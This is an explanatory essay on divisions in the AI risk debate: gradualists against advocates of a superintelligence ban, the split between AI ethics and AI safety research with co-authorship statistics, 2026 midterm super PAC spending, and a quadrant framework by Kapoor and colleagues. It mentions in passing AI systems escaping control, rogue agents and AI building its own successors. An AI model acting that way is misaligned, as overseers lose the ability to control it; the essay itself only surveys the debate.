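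The disagreement matters for policy because a gradualist can support testing, incident reports and staged release, each of which produces lessons for the next system. If people get only one attempt, those measures mostly let companies continue development. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, took the stricter line, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the institute. Amodei thought a halt was unrealistic.

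The statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, national security risks and possible extinction as reasons for concern, so fear of loss of control is not the only reason to sign. Fear of misuse can also be a reason to oppose a ban. To enforce one, governments would have to inspect data centres worldwide, and Suleyman had warned in *The Coming Wave* that strict containment could require a surveillance state.

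This dispute comes closest to setting misuse against loss of control. Gradualists tend to talk more about misuse, because people who think developers may keep control of AI have to care who uses it, but they still worry about loss of control.

The two groups attack each other. In September 2025 a campaigner, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop developing advanced AI. But their networks and money are hard to separate. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round.

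By late 2026 people also disagreed about whether policy could still help. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that some people in the AI safety community had given up on it because they feared that AI would soon build its own successors. They call this attitude defeatist and premature. The same week, California put forward proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, measures that both gradualists and supporters of a halt could back.

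### Present harms against future catastrophe

The closest thing to a conflict between camps is the dispute between AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions and exploited labour, and AI safety researchers, who study how advanced systems might fail or escape control. It became widely known in March 2023, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues criticised the pause letter.

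Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. They counted the 2,874 papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. They then labelled each author according to the papers that author had written.

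Next they built a network linking people who had written a paper together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people with the same label, safety or ethics. It was 83.1%, compared with about 50% for two groups of equal size that mixed at random.

The 83.1% figure shows that co-authors usually lean the same way. It does not show that most researchers work in only one field, since 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, which includes only those with at least two papers, are mixed. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be both. Every link across the divide must therefore involve at least one mixed author, whom Roytburg and Miller must have assigned to one side or the other. Part of this agreement between co-authors is automatic, because a joint paper counts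 towards the label of everyone who wrote it.

Roytburg and Miller's evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network. The distance between the fields is clearer from the share of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher who were within five links of each other, which was only 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

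The study leaves out journals, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It also measures co-authorship, which shows who works together but not who reads whom.

### How the two literatures treat each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The table shows the four types of paper that result from these scores, omitting 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

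| Type | What the papers do | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no discussion of the other field | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Put both sets of concerns side by side without debating them | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreements and look for joint problems | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
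| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Open conflict is rare in research papers, and ethics researchers start most of it. Some of them argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers are more likely to mention ethics (40% do) than ethics papers are to mention safety (25%), but they seldom discuss it in depth.

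The word "disengagement" probably overstates how deliberate the silence is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a refusal to engage, but they apply the label to every paper that scores low on both scales. A paper on a new way of inspecting a neural network may have no reason to discuss housing discrimination. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement was only moderate at first, and it improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

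The few papers that engage with the other framing do so mostly on questions of values. About 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. Some apply a safety technique to the question of whose values a system should follow, and others express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into one target. None of the bridging or confrontational papers covers making models robust against attack, which is a large part of ordinary safety research and is directly relevant to misuse.

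Differences in training and in ideas of good evidence may explain part of the distance between AI safety and ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Most participants came from a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so the survey probably missed those least interested in the other field.

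### Does the label of two camps make things worse?

The hostility is easier to find outside research papers. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, first posted in December 2023, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list accusations from both sides. Critics from the ethics side have traced safety research to eugenics and called it a distraction that suits AI companies. People on the safety side have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, and did not name those who commented on their draft because they considered the subject too sensitive.

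Bristow and colleagues mainly argue that describing the field as two groups feeds the conflict. Political scientists call it ideological sorting when people's opinions on separate questions line up into a few exclusive groups. Sorting makes it easier to stereotype opponents. It also leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side on some point and can explain it to their own. A researcher who worries about both biased policing and rogue machines could be one, but may keep quiet if everyone expects a choice between the two. Bristow and colleagues draw this mechanism from research on other conflicts and do not test it on AI, so it is plausible but unproven in this case.

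They also think two groups are too few to describe the range of opinion. Open-source developers, investors, security specialists and people who want to accelerate AI fit neither group. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI into four stories: hype, doom, denial and normalcy.

Bristow and colleagues still accept that the groups differ. Ethics researchers generally think an uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, while safety researchers think it will eventually be possible to build one. This leads to many of their disputes about money and urgency. When weighing harm, safety researchers also tend to consider the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

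Ethics researchers and safety researchers both fear some form of misuse. Ethics researchers write about police surveillance and fake sexual images, and safety researchers write about terrorists with pathogens. Only the safety researchers take loss of control seriously, so people who follow the quarrel in the press could easily mistake it for a dispute between misuse and loss of control.

The two sides' funding is partly separate. When Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, her backers included the Ford and MacArthur foundations, whereas Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have been important funders of safety work. The split is much weaker on legislation. Lofgren's objection to SB 1047 resembled the ethics side's arguments, but Bristow and colleagues point out that both groups support many of the same policies, including independent access for people who test AI systems.

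### Slowing AI against speeding it up

Since 2025 the clearest contest over AI in American politics has been about how much to restrain the industry. Much of the money dedicated to this contest is in super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes its purpose as blocking state rules and punishing legislators who push for them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors whose firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

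Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later as a rival. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Both networks run one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither is tied to a single party.

The AI super PACs fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total for the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was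 hardly a vote against regulation.

The two networks are real camps if judged by their money and their opposite positions on a law. But they disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should write them. The law covers both misuse and loss of control, and neither network campaigns to prioritize one danger over the other.

The general election disappointed both networks. They and similar groups spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed lost. In South Carolina's Senate race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and suggests that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Voters were angry mainly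 about data centres and jobs. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition influenced important races as Democrats won control of Congress. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that voters had taken a side on extinction or terrorism.

### Allies across party lines

The dispute over how fast to develop AI largely cuts across party lines, as the October 2025 statement on superintelligence shows. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter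 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 70,000 signatures.

Such agreement can be shallow. Bannon and Rice may want a ban for different reasons, and signatories did not have to agree on which agency would enforce it or what would count as superintelligence. The statement shows that a politician can oppose superintelligence without joining a recognised side, but not that such people would vote for the same bill.

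Republicans have disagreed among themselves about regulating AI. In 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Josh Hawley opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that would suit it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Nine months later Hawley investigated OpenAI and held his hearing on rogue agents, while Trump promised not to slow AI down.

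Hawley and Trump disagree only partly about which danger is greater. Hawley has worried about corporate power since before ChatGPT, and Trump about falling behind China. Hawley can cite either misuse or loss of control as a reason to hold companies liable, while Trump can answer both by saying that America must lead.

### A position between the poles

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer another way to classify views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They use two axes, how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. Many AI executives score high on the first axis and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's harshest critics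 in the same quadrant because they also think nearly everything depends on how fast AI improves. The opposite quadrant contains people who want technology to fit existing institutions and who work to limit its adoption.

Disagreement over whether institutions will have time to respond helps explain why Altman and Yudkowsky can sound alike about what superintelligence could do while wanting opposite policies. People can disagree about this whether they worry about misuse or loss of control, because either danger looks different to someone who expects institutions to have that time.

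Kapoor and colleagues say they take both AI and the obstacles seriously. In their medical example, an optimist says that superintelligence will soon cure most diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the delay but would then ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. On risk, they want alignment to be one defence among several and resilience to become central. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on these questions.

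Kapoor and colleagues believe that too few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and that this shortage has polarised those who take only one of them seriously. They offer no measurement of this, and the shortage could just as well result from polarisation. Their map also has little room for people who accept that institutions change slowly and fear AI for that reason, since a system that improves within months could outpace the laws meant to contain it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, though their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of AI that automates its own research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written, and the team plans to repeat the tests as the models improve.
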